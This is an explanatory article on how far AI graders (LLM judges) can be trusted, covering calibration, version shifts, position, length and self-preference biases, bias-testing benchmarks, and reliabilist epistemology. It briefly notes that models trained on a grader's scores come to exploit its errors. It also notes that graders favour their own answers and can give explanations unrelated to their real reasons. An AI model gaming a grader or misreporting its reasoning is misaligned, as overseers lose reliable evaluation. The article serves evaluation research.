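| 100 | 160 |

The paper recommends 30 to 100 anchors, but even ten provided most of the benefit. This is because a grader's errors on individual essays are about 160 points even after the offset is removed. An offset estimated from *n* anchors is therefore off by about 160/√*n*, or 51 points for ten anchors and 16 for a hundred. With ten anchors, this independent error raises the total only to √(160² + 51²), or 168 points, and adding more anchors can't bring it below 160.

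The remaining errors are serious. With 100 anchors, Nova Lite still put 26% of the essays on the wrong side of the pass mark, wrongly failing 10% and wrongly passing 16%.

A single offset may also not fit both weak and strong answers. On the ENEM essays, the graders averaged 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth and 216 below it for the strongest. Errors in the human scores would produce some of this pattern, since an essay that people scored too low is more likely to be in the bottom fifth. Each English essay had two independent human scores, so Sunkavalli could group the essays by one score and compare the graders with the other. The pattern remained in two of the four English sets, disappeared in one and reversed in the last. A user should therefore compare the offsets for weak and strong answers before applying the same correction to all. The grader also needs to score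 the anchors with the exact prompt it will use for the other answers, because rewording the English prompt changed which graders were harshest.

### Check again after a version change

A constant offset cancels out when the same grader scores two models, since both lose the same number of points. It may not cancel if the grader changes between the two tests. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer versions on the ENEM essays.

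| Change of version | Shift in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

The largest shift is 13% of the scale. If a school switched its grader from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between one year and the next, its average would fall by 133 points even if the students wrote equally well. A developer comparing two chatbots could likewise mistake a change of grader for a difference in quality. The direction of a shift is hard to predict, since Claude Sonnet became more lenient with one update and much harsher with the next.

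Users can detect these changes without new expert labels by comparing the old and new versions' scores on the same anchor items. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, but the 19-point shift required about 100 essays. Users should choose fixed versions where the provider offers them, and keep the anchors in case the provider withdraws one.

All the graders ran on Amazon's cloud service, so some of the shifts may come from the platform rather than the models. The distinction matters little to a user who gets the model from the same service.

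### Run the same comparison again

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare the same 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. The pairs were chosen to be close in quality. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts for a pair differed from that pair's most common verdict, but this rate varied widely between pairs. The median was only 4% for one grader and 6% for the other, while 28% of the pairs had rates above 20%.

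Two runs give different verdicts more often than these figures suggest. If 20% of runs choose A and 80% choose B, two runs will disagree 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time.

The study doesn't isolate randomness, because it also shuffled the order of the two answers between runs. A grader that always chose the first answer would appear to change its verdict half the time. Setting the model's *sampling temperature* (unrelated to temperature scaling) to zero, which removes most of the deliberate randomness in its output, reduced the average rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. One pair still had a rate of 50%. Yagubyan suggests that small computational differences on OpenAI's servers cause the remaining changes, but position bias could also explain them if the order still varied. A user can separate the two causes by repeating the comparison in a fixed order and then swapping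 the answers.

A majority vote over repeated runs makes the verdict more stable. A single run matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time, and it took 11 runs to reach 95% on average. For the less stable pairs, 15 runs reached only 90%. These figures measure how quickly the vote settles, not how often it is right, because they compare the grader with its own majority.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* compared how consistently two small graders scored answers with how well their scores matched people's. Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B each scored 300 answers three times. The answers came from GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards. Llama gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen did so for 92.3%. Their correlations with the average score of nine people were only 0.28 for Llama and 0.34 for Qwen. On a scale of 0 to 100, Llama scored the answers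 23 points too high on average, and Qwen 9.5 points too high.

### Why averaging does not remove bias

Part of a grader's error on an item changes randomly from run to run. The rest stays the same, including both its overall offset and any tendency to misjudge that particular item. If *b* is the offset, *d* the typical size of the item-specific errors and *e* that of the random ones, the average squared error after *k* runs is:

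*b*² + *d*² + *e*²/*k*

More runs reduce only the last term. In Sunkavalli's study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an offset of −189 points and a typical error of 243 after three runs. If its random error was average for the 12 graders, about 43 points, the formula gives these results:

| Treatment of Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores | Typical error, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| One run | 246 |
| Average of three runs | 243 |
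| Average of unlimited runs | 242 |
| Average of three runs, offset removed | 153 |

Unlimited reruns would improve the score by four points, while removing the offset would improve it by 90.

Repeating a pass-or-fail grading and taking the majority verdict can make an error more likely. Suppose a grader gives the wrong verdict on one answer in 30% of runs and on another in 70%. A majority vote over 11 runs reduces the chance of error on the first answer to 8%, but raises it to 92% on the second. The votes on both answers tend to split about 70–30, so the user can't tell from them which answer the grader usually gets wrong.

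## Look for biases that agreement figures hide

Grading an answer again doesn't remove a grader's bias, and comparing its verdicts with trusted labels may not reveal it. Suppose that in the running example, 540 of the 600 correct answers are long, and only 40 of the 400 incorrect ones are. A program that passes every long answer and fails every short one would have a true-positive rate, true-negative rate and accuracy of 90%, and a kappa of 0.79. Its accuracy and kappa would both be better than the grader's 85% and 0.68, although it never checks whether an answer is right. The fault would only show when the program graded answers from a model that writes long wrong ones, because it would pass them all.

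Something similar may have happened in one of Rao and Callison-Burch's nine test sets, which contains answers written by ChatGPT and by Reddit users. A rule based only on which of the two wrote an answer matched the human label 68.1% of the time. The graders matched the human label between 65.0% and 71.7% of the time, and none differed significantly from the rule in accuracy. These results give no reason to think the graders were doing anything better than reacting to ChatGPT's style, though they don't prove that the graders were reacting to it.

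A bias can also stay hidden because the labellers share it. If they, like the grader, accept long answers too readily, every shared mistake counts as agreement, and more labels from the same people won't reveal the bias.

### Edit an answer and grade it again

A direct test for bias is to change one feature of an answer that doesn't affect its correctness, then grade both versions. The verdicts should match, so the user counts how often they differ. This test doesn't need trusted labels, because the two versions are equally correct even if nobody knows whether they are right.

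The converse test changes the correctness and keeps the style, for example by putting a wrong step into a long, well-written proof. The verdict should then change. A user needs both tests because a program that accepts every answer would do perfectly on the first and fail the second completely. The program that goes by length would fail both.

Some verdicts change even when nobody edits the answer, so the user should also grade the unedited version twice. If 5% of verdicts change without an edit and 7% change with one, the edit had little effect.

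In *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (2026), Zhou, Huang and colleagues distinguish biases from ordinary errors. A grader makes an error if it accepts 7 as the square root of 36 because it can't do the arithmetic. It has a bias if it rejects that answer in plain text but accepts it with an invented citation. A more capable model might fix the error without fixing the bias.

### A hundred pairs in both orders

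Order is the easiest feature to test because the user only has to swap the two answers, without rewriting either. The usual measure, for a grader that can't declare a tie, is:

position bias = share of comparisons won by the first answer, over both orders − ½

Suppose a grader compares 100 pairs of answers in both orders, making 200 comparisons.

| Result over the two orders | Pairs | Comparisons won by the first answer |
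|---|---|---|
| The same answer wins both times | 80 | 80 |
| Whichever answer comes first wins | 16 | 32 |
| Whichever answer comes second wins | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 112 |

The position bias is 112/200 − ½, or 0.06, but the grader reversed its verdict on 20 of the 100 pairs. If those 20 had split evenly, ten favouring each position, the bias would be zero with just as many reversals, so it is best to report the reversal rate as well. The actual split of 16 to 4 is unlikely to be chance, since 20 tosses of a fair coin would come out at least that uneven only about 1% of the time.

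Graders can reverse their preferences very often when the order of the two texts is swapped. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had three models compare news summaries in both orders. GPT-4 reversed its preference on 25% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 on 58% and Llama 2 on 89%. Those models are obsolete, but newer graders also reversed many verdicts in Norman and colleagues' tests.

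A user can average the grader's confidence over the two orders, as *Who can we trust?* (2026) does. If the grader gives answer A an 80% chance of being better when A comes first and 50% when it comes second, the average is 65%. The user can instead record a tie when the two verdicts conflict. Either method stops the order from favouring one answer, but the user still can't tell from either one which answer is better in each of the 20 conflicting pairs.

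### Length, style, format and author

Other features take more care, because an edit can easily change the quality of the answer too.

| Feature | Edit | What could spoil the test |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Expand or shorten the answer without changing its claims | The longer version may explain something that deserves credit |
| Writing style | Add grammar mistakes or use informal language | The new wording may be less precise |
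| Format | Add or remove headings, blank lines or indentation | Indentation changes the meaning of some program code |
| Named author | Put a different name on the same answer | The grader may have good reason to expect better work from one author |

When a test for bias pairs a right answer with a wrong one, the attractive feature should go on the wrong one. If it went on the right one, a biased grader would give the correct verdict for a bad reason. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) follows this rule in two of its tests. One adds invented citations and scholarly jargon to the wrong answers. The other adds equations and headings to the wrong answers and leaves the right ones in plain text.

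JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, tests 12 biases in this way. It starts from pairs of answers that people have ranked. For most of the biases, Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote both answers, removing a feature such as length or confident wording from the better one and adding it to the worse one. Gemini 2.5 Pro then discarded rewritten pairs in which the better answer no longer seemed better, leaving 4,504 test pairs in all.

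The main measure is the share of originally correct verdicts that became wrong after the edit. The table gives this share for three of the biases and for all 12 together, and the last column gives the fall in overall accuracy.

| Grader | Accuracy before | Length | Formatting | Position | All 12 | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.1% | 66.0% | 41.1% | 52.8% | 35.2% | 21.5 points |
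| Qwen3 8B | 75.8% | 41.2% | 22.4% | 45.8% | 22.2% | 10.3 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.4% | 22.5% | 17.6% | 7.9% | 11.8% | 4.9 points |
| Kimi K2 | 80.4% | 13.0% | 12.2% | 25.4% | 12.4% | 2.2 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.9% | 11.2% | 22.1% | 9.6% | 10.2% | 2.1 points |

For the better graders, the fall in accuracy is much smaller than the share of reversals. After the edits, 384 of Claude's correct verdicts became wrong, but 291 of its wrong ones became correct. The reversal share counts only the first group and includes changes that would have happened without an edit, so it probably overstates Claude's bias. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 1,087 verdicts became wrong and only 118 became correct, which is hard to explain without a strong bias.

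Accuracy on the unedited pairs predicts bias poorly. Zhou and colleagues also tested reward models, which score each answer and are often used to train other models. Two reward models, both built on Llama 3.1 8B, were 83.0% and 83.1% accurate before the edits. After the edits, the first reversed 11.4% of its correct verdicts and the second reversed 23.3%.

In the tests for gender and race bias, the better answer opened with a statement such as "I am a woman" or "I am black". One reward model reversed 55% of its correct verdicts when the statements about race were added. Part of this effect may come from adding an irrelevant sentence, whichever group it names. A user could separate that from bias by testing the same sentence with different identities.

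The benchmark may also miss biases that most graders share. If an invented citation persuaded Gemini 2.5 Pro as well, the pair would have been discarded before any other grader saw it. People should check at least a sample of the discarded pairs.

### Writing style in mathematics, programming and essays

*Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (Jadhav, Danve and Shaw, March 2026) tested whether graders can ignore writing style when the prompt tells them to. The researchers wrote answers to 60 questions, 20 each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They made three versions of each answer, one with grammar errors, one in informal language and one with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. One informal solution to an equation ends "just divide by 2 and boom x = 4".

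Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B graded the 60 original answers and the 180 edited ones on a scale of 1 to 10. Both models took points off the essays despite instructions in the prompt not to penalise grammar, spelling, style or informal language.

| Edit to the essay | Points lost with Llama | Points lost with Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
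| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

All six of these penalties were statistically significant. Of the 12 results for mathematics and programming, the only significant one was a loss of 0.40 points for non-native phrasing when Qwen graded mathematics. The penalties may have nearly disappeared because a correct solution to an equation is easy to recognise in any style. But both models gave nearly full marks to most mathematics answers, so the scale may have been too coarse to show a small penalty.

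The essay results are less clear evidence of bias than they seem, because rewriting an argument in slang may really weaken it. Jadhav and colleagues wrote the answers and set the human scores themselves, and no independent examiner checked that the quality had stayed the same. If the edits did preserve quality, they are right to conclude that instructions in the prompt are not enough to prevent bias. They can't tell whether the instructions reduced the bias, because they never ran the graders without them.

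### Change the correctness and keep the style

Dev and colleagues' *Judge Reliability Harness*, free software from RAND that produces edited versions of a user's own test answers, includes the converse test. GPT-4o mini rewrote answers to reverse the correct verdict, for example by making them clearly break the grading rules, but kept their topic and structure. It also made versions with the same content but a different layout, wording or length.

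GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick graded the results. The table shows how often their verdicts matched the expected ones, averaged over the four models. FORTRESS and HarmBench test whether an AI model gives harmful help, and PERSUADE contains school essays marked from 1 to 6.

| Test | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited answer, graded repeatedly | 83.3% | 68.2% | 37.5% |
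| Layout changed in three ways | 72.5–82.5% | 50.0–61.7% | 35.0–52.5% |
| Reworded | 57.5% | 71.7% | 60.0% |
| Lengthened | 65.0% | 76.7% | 42.5% |
| Correct verdict reversed | 50.0% | 63.3% | Not tested |

On FORTRESS, the graders gave the expected verdict on only half of the reversed answers, the same as guessing between pass and fail. Some of the unexpected verdicts may be due to faults in the test. Gemini 3 Pro checked whether each edit had worked, but when its safety rules prevented this, GPT-4o mini checked its own edits.

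Of the three datasets, only HarmBench supports Dev and colleagues' conclusion that changes in layout do more damage than changes in wording. On PERSUADE, the graders matched the expected score on 37.5% of unedited essays and on 35% to 52.5% of those with changed layouts, which shows no clear damage from layout. On FORTRESS, rewording did more damage than changing the layout.

These figures are also very imprecise because most of the tests used only about ten answers. If a grader gets five out of ten right, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 76%. The tests are more useful as a design to repeat with several hundred answers than as a ranking of the four models.

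A fourth benchmark, AgentHarm, tested whether graders could identify both violations and compliance in records of AI agents carrying out tasks. The software added a subtle rule violation to 16 records and changed the agent's actions to comply with the rules in another 16. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly labelled 15 of the compliant records but only 11 of the violations, while Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly labelled 12 compliant records and 14 violations. Both graders were 81% accurate overall, but a user looking for dangerous behaviour would miss more of it with Claude.

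Automatic edits need human review. In AgentHarm, people had to correct 14 of the 16 records with violations, mainly because GPT-4o's safety rules interfered with writing them.

### Does a grader favour its own answers?

*Self-preference* is a grader's tendency to favour answers from its own model. In Panickssery and colleagues' study, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each compared their own summaries with summaries by the other two models and by people. All three gave their own summaries higher scores than the other graders gave them. GPT-4 also picked out its own summary from a pair 73.5% of the time.

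Panickssery and colleagues suspected that models favour their own text because they recognise it. They trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on up to 500 examples to recognise their own summaries, and the versions that did this better also showed stronger self-preference. The researchers note that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. In a more direct test, they named the author of each summary, sometimes swapping the names. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary carried their own name. On the other set, and with Llama 2 on both, swapping the names made no clear difference.

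A model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) accounts for this by subtracting an independent judgement of quality from the score a grader gives its own answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics, code and factual questions, where a computer can check the answers. In mathematics, when only one of the two answers was correct and two large models preferred their own, they were right more than 95% of the time. But when the larger Qwen model was wrong and its opponent was right, it still chose its own answer 86% of the time.

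These two figures are compatible because a strong model is seldom wrong when the other model is right. Suppose a grader compares its own answers with another model's in 100 pairs, exactly one answer in each pair is correct, and the grader's own answer is correct in 90. If it chooses its own answer in all 90 of those pairs and in 8 of the other 10, it is right in 90 of the 98 cases where it prefers its own answer (92%). It also prefers its own answer in 8 of the 10 cases where that answer is wrong (80%).

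Even the 86% may not show favouritism. A model that can't solve a problem is likely to grade answers to it badly, and might have chosen the same wrong answer whichever model wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the grader's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. The difference between the two results measures how much the grader favours its own answers.

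| Grader and task | Average probability of choosing its own inferior answer | Another model's inferior answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, factual questions | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, factual questions | 35.5% | 35.2% | +0.3 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 points |

Over 37,448 comparisons, this control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average, leaving 10.4%. The average hides large differences between models because negative results, like the one for GPT-4, offset the clear favouritism of others. On factual questions, 7 of the 11 graders still favoured themselves by a statistically significant amount.

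The result for GPT-4 is the opposite of what Panickssery and colleagues found on the same kind of summaries. But it depends on GPT-5's verdicts on which summaries were better, and the replacement summaries may have been better than GPT-4's own. Roytburg and colleagues made sure that both had lost to the same competing summary, but one could have lost by a smaller margin than the other.

Another explanation is that graders score familiar text higher, whoever wrote it. Researchers measure familiarity with *perplexity*, which is low when a text is easy for a model to predict. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared graders' harmful self-preference with how they treated other models' answers in the most familiar quarter of the texts. The ratio was 1.48 for programming problems and 1.03 for medical conversations, where 1 would mean no self-preference.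 Familiarity therefore doesn't explain the effect in programming, and the medical conversations showed little self-preference to explain.

Self-preference matters most when a developer uses its own model to grade its own work. For its September 2026 index, Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of its research AI leads, so favouritism could have raised the result. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends reserving one family of models for grading and never testing it. This may not remove the bias completely, because different developers train their models on much of the same text.

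### When a panel of graders helps

Using several graders and taking a majority vote can cancel their separate mistakes. If three graders are each wrong on 15% of answers, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on only 6.1%:

3 × 0.15² × 0.85 + 0.15³ = 0.061

A majority vote doesn't remove errors that all the graders share. Suppose three graders are all wrong on the same 10% of answers and make independent mistakes on the rest, so that each is wrong on 15% overall. The majority will be wrong on about 10.8%. Adding more graders with the same weakness cannot reduce this below 10%.

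*Who can we trust?* cites a 2024 study by Verga and colleagues in which a varied panel of smaller models did better than one large grader and was less biased towards its own family of models. However, Rao and Callison-Burch cite Goel and colleagues (2025), who found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. They also cite a study of more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different developers.

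Rao and Callison-Burch compared Jev, which returns only probabilities, with three ordinary language models that can reason before they answer. They took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven test sets with graded scales, 84 in all, and looked at the three models' verdicts on the same items. Of those 252 verdicts, 242 (96%) repeated Jev's wrong answer, although one might expect such different graders to make different mistakes.

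Some repetition would happen by chance, particularly if all the graders tend to mark low. To estimate how much, Rao and Callison-Burch checked how often each language model gave the same wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and human label. Those rates predicted that 50.3% of the errors would be repeated. More expensive models from the same three developers did little better, repeating 94.8% of the errors.

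The graders may not always have been at fault. On the test sets with several human raters, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on items where the raters disagreed. But Rao and Callison-Burch also found that graders made the same errors on items where the raters were unanimous. One possible cause is shared training material. The other model of Jev's type in the study, Perplexity's Decider, was trained partly on examples that an OpenAI model had labelled, and one of the three language models was closely related to that model.

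A panel of these graders that took the middle verdict was not significantly more accurate than the best single grader in any version of the experiment. Dev and colleagues found much the same on a far smaller scale. Their best panel of three was right on 90.6% of the AgentHarm records, the same as GPT-4o alone.

Agreement within a panel is therefore weak evidence that its verdict is right. On all seven test sets with graded scales, the graders agreed with one another more than with the human labels. On essays by English learners, the average weighted kappa was 0.38 between graders but only 0.18 between grader and label. Poor labels could also produce this pattern, but a user who saw only the agreement between graders couldn't tell whether the labels or the graders were at fault.

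*Who can we trust?* proposes a way to give better graders more weight without any human labels. It extends the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a score *s* and predicts how often one answer beats another:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*s*_A − *s*_B))

If A's score is one point higher, A should win 73% of the time. The extension adds a number for each grader that reflects how reliable its preferences appear to be, and estimates these numbers and the answers' scores together from the comparisons alone. According to the paper, this ranks answers better than simply averaging the graders. The graders that gain the most weight tend to be those whose preferences don't go in circles (preferring A to B and B to C, but C to A).

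This can help when some graders are erratic, but it doesn't reveal a bias they share. A program that always preferred the longer answer would never prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and a panel of such programs would agree perfectly. To find out whether a second grader is worth adding, a user needs some trusted labels to check how often the second is right when the first is wrong.

### Biases that nobody listed

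Controlled edits only test features that someone has thought of. To find others, a user can read the answers in the labelled sample that the grader got wrong and look for what they have in common. Rao and Callison-Burch did this after noticing that their graders marked the learners' essays too low. Human raters gave one of the top two levels in 36.3% of ratings, while Jev and the three language models each did so in at most 4.2%. The researchers suspect that the human raters followed conventions that the graders' instructions left out, although a general tendency among the graders to avoid top marks would also explain the gap.

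An explanation found this way is only a guess until it passes a test on new answers. If someone checks 20 irrelevant features at the usual 5% significance level, about one will seem to matter by chance. Rao and Callison-Burch call their explanation exploratory and suggest testing it by giving the graders sample essays for each level.

The user should repeat the search for biases when the models being graded change. Training or selecting models on a grader's scores tends to favor those that exploit its errors, including errors too rare to notice in the original sample.

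## Judge whether the grader's record justifies belief in a verdict

Labelled samples and bias tests give a user a record of how the grader has performed. The record covers many verdicts, but the user wants to know whether to believe a particular one. Reliabilism, the view that justified beliefs come from reliable processes, makes the most direct use of such a record.

### Goldman's process reliabilism

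Alvin Goldman set out the theory in 1979. He began by observing that a person can have excellent grounds for a belief without being justified in holding it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) gives the example of Arthur, who justifiably believes two claims that together imply a third. He believes the third only because he hopes it is true, so that belief is unjustified even though he has good grounds for it.

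Goldman concluded that a belief is justified if the process that produced it is reliable. Perception, memory and good reasoning mostly lead to true beliefs, while guesswork and wishful thinking often lead to false ones. Reasoning needs an extra condition, because even valid reasoning from false premises can lead to false conclusions. A conclusion is justified if the reasoning usually leads from truths to truths and the premises are also justified.

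Goldman did not say exactly how reliable a process must be. The threshold can be below 100% but is presumably well above 50%. In the running example, 83% of passes are right, which may or may not be enough. If it is enough, a user could justifiably believe that any one of the 120 wrongly passed answers was correct, because a justified belief can be false.

The process is less obvious when someone accepts a grader's verdict. Most reliabilists count only what happens in the believer's own head, which here would be reading the word "pass" and believing it. That is the same whether the grader is excellent or gives verdicts at random. Sanford Goldberg argues that the process can extend to other people. Suppose an informant forms a belief by a process that falls just short of the standard for justification, and a careful listener accepts the informant's word. Goldberg holds that the listener's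 belief is unjustified too, although the listener did nothing wrong. By the same reasoning, the process behind the user's belief includes the grader's computation.

The user could also infer this belief from two premises: that the grader passed answer 17, and that its passes are usually right. Goldman's extra condition then applies, so the user must be justified in believing the second premise.

### Which record bears on one pass

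Any process fits many descriptions, and each may have a different success rate, so a reliabilist has to say which description counts. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, give the example of Smith, who looks out of a window and sees a maple tree. She has used vision, recognised a tree by the shape of its leaves, and identified the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction (the window pane). Vision is fairly reliable, but identifying trees behind solid obstructions usually isn't.

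The same problem arises for the example grader when it marks a model that gets 20% of its answers right. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 questions are easy and 500 are hard, and the model gets 180 of the easy ones and 20 of the hard ones right. The grader has its usual true-positive and true-negative rates on both halves.

| Description of the process | Share of resulting beliefs that are true |
|---|---|
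| Accepting any verdict from this grader | 75% |
| Accepting a pass | 44% |
| Accepting a pass on an easy question | 64% |
| Accepting a pass on a hard question | 12% |
| Accepting this grader's pass on this exact answer | 100% or 0% |

If justification requires 70% reliability, a user who believes a grader's pass verdict on a hard question is justified under the first description but not under the second or fourth. Under the last description, being justified is the same as being right, so nobody could have a justified false belief.

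Conee and Feldman set three conditions for a solution. It must follow a general rule instead of choosing a description case by case. The reliability it assigns must fit plausible judgements about which beliefs are justified. The rule also can't covertly rely on another theory of justification, for example by sorting processes into "belief based on good evidence" and "belief based on bad evidence". They examine rules based on common sense, science and context, and reject all three.

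Defenders of common sense have since added some evidence. In a study by Martin Jönsson, people watched clips of characters reaching conclusions and largely agreed on the verb for how each character had done it. Their estimates of each process's reliability also matched their judgements of whether the beliefs were justified. But most people would probably say that our user "asked the grader", which covers both passes and fails and gives a reliability of 75%. Conee and Feldman object that everyday categories are too broad in this way. A quick glance, for instance, can justify the belief that there is a tree in the garden but not a belief about how many leaves it has.

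James Beebe proposes a more scientific rule. It starts with everything produced by the same information-processing procedure and narrows this to the broadest group that no statistically relevant factor can divide further. The rule excludes the 75% figure, because dividing the verdicts into passes and fails changes the success rate (98% of the fails are right). It also excludes the 44% figure, because the success rate among passes varies with difficulty. Critics object that the divisions may continue until the group contains only true beliefs or only false ones, as in the last row of the table.

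A third reply is that the context picks out the description. Conee and Feldman accept that it sometimes does. In their example, a man can start his old car by rolling it downhill, jump-starting it, or praying and turning the key. When he jump-starts it and calls the process reliable, everyone knows which process he means. Conee and Feldman deny that context usually identifies one process in ordinary talk about knowledge. But someone deciding whether to act on a pass is much like the car owner, because they have already separated passes from fails.

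Goldman later replied that we can call a process reliable without describing it precisely. Someone who watches a basketball player sink more than 80% of her shots can tell that her technique is reliable without being able to describe it exactly. This works when every sensible description gives a similar figure, but here the figures range from 12% to 75%.

None of these replies gives a rule that works for every belief, but the user can still reject the 75% figure. Of the grader's 750 correct verdicts on this model, 560 are fails, which don't help someone relying on a pass. The user should choose the narrowest group they can recognise without knowing whether the answer is correct, as long as it contains enough labelled answers. If experts have labelled only ten passes on hard questions and found one of them right, the true share of correct passes could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to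 about 45%.

This advice makes the choice of record depend on what the user has measured. That brings it close to *evidentialism*, the view that a belief is justified if the believer's evidence supports it, which is the main rival of reliabilism. In *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, Beddor (2026) is cautiously optimistic that a theory combining the two can avoid the problems of each.

The record also has to come from the right period. Matthew Frise points out that weather forecasts are more reliable now than they were twenty years ago, and asks which years count when we judge a belief based on a forecast. A grader's record divides most clearly where its version changes, since an update can suddenly alter its verdicts.

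### Computational reliabilism and its three indicators

In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) adapted Goldman's theory to computer simulations. A simulation carries out far more steps than anyone could check, so if justification required checking each one, nobody would be justified in believing the result. They argue that reliability is enough, and that researchers can establish it from outside the simulation. They list four sources of reliability: checking the simulation against its mathematics and against the world, comparing different models of the same thing, the past successes and failures of the methods, and expert knowledge.

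*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends this *computational reliabilism* to algorithms in general and groups the evidence into three kinds of "reliability indicator". *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) turns these into checklists for teams of people and AI systems. All three kinds can also be applied to a grader.

| Indicator | What it covers | What to look for in a grader |
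|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | Accuracy, error rates, and how well the system copes with new conditions | True-positive and true-negative rates on the model being graded, results for separate groups of questions, repeatability, and verdicts that survive a change of order or layout |
| Scientific practice | Whether the system uses sound concepts and knowledge of the field | A rubric that describes correctness and not merely good presentation, a reference answer that an expert has checked, and a rule for unsettled answers |
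| Social assessment | Debate, replication and correction by people who can challenge the results | A published prompt and labelled sample, tests by people who did not build the grader, a way to contest verdicts, and new tests after updates |

Durán thinks good performance is not enough. His main example is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 on more than 1,850 identity photographs to classify people as criminals or non-criminals by their faces. Its AUC was 0.954, which means that it would rank a random criminal's photo above a random non-criminal's about 95% of the time. Durán misreports this as an accuracy of about 95%. He argues that even such a high figure doesn't justify believing that someone is a criminal, because who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the network used none of the research on crime.

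The program that judges answers by their length is a similar case. Despite its 90% accuracy, it does well on only part of the first indicator and fails the second completely.

This seems to conflict with Durán's own definition, which counts an algorithm as reliable if it produces true outputs most of the time. He answers that reliability is a tendency and not just a track record. He doubts that the face classifier would do as well on a larger and more varied set of photos, and the length program would certainly fail on long wrong answers. The second and third indicators are then evidence about whether good results will continue. In Durán's medical example, IBM's Watson for Oncology was accurate in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local doctors' best diagnosis.

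Durán admits that he has no general method for weighing the indicators against each other. So if a grader has very low error rates but a vague rubric, its user can't work out from his theory whether belief in its verdicts is justified.

### How the grader reached its verdict

Those who favour transparency object that a good record does not explain how an algorithm reached a particular output. They think people are justified in believing the output only if they can trace how the algorithm produced it. Durán replies that Wu and Zhang could trace every classification to particular facial measurements and still have no reason to think anyone was a criminal.

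The reply shows that tracing an output is not enough to justify it, but it doesn't show that tracing is useless. Durán himself rejects the face classifier partly because he knows it used only facial traits. In a note, he acknowledges that a defender of transparency could make a similar point.

Conee and Feldman describe two people who form the same true belief from the same clue. Smith recognises an elm by the distinctive notches around the edge of a leaf. Jones counts the notches, divides by six, gets nine, and concludes that the tree is an elm because nine is the magic number for elms. Only elms have leaves like this, so Jones would be right every time he used his method on one. Most people would still say that only Smith is justified. A reliabilist can agree by classing Jones's method as numerology, which is unreliable in general, but that choice of description needs a defence too.

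How the grader reaches its verdicts matters to a user mainly because it affects whether the grader's record will hold for new answers, as with the length program. The grader's written explanation is weak evidence of how it works, because a model can write a plausible explanation that has little to do with what caused the verdict. A better test is to change one feature of an answer, keep the rest the same, and see whether the verdict changes.

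### A reliable grader that nobody has checked

Laurence BonJour's best-known objection to reliabilism concerns Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance. Norman has no evidence either way about whether such a power is possible or whether he has it. One day he finds himself believing that the President is in New York City. The belief is true and comes from a reliable process, so reliabilism seems to imply that it is justified. BonJour thinks it clearly isn't, because as far as Norman can tell, nothing supports the belief.

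A user could be in a similar position if they picked a grader because it was cheap and never tested it, but 97% of its passes happened to be right. Goldman's first principle implies that this user's belief in a pass is as well justified as that of a colleague who tested the same grader on several hundred labelled answers.

Reliabilists have answered BonJour in several ways. Goldman later suggested that people judge a belief by comparing its source with a mental list of approved and disapproved processes. Clairvoyance resembles the disapproved ones, so Norman's belief seems unjustified even to people told that his power is reliable. This explains the reaction to Norman, but it doesn't tell a user whether graders belong among the approved processes. Jack Lyons instead adds a requirement that beliefs not based on reasoning come from a system, such as vision, that developed through a combination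 of learning and innate constraints. Trust in a grader has no such origin, so on his view a belief in its verdict would have to rest on other justified beliefs, presumably including one about the grader.

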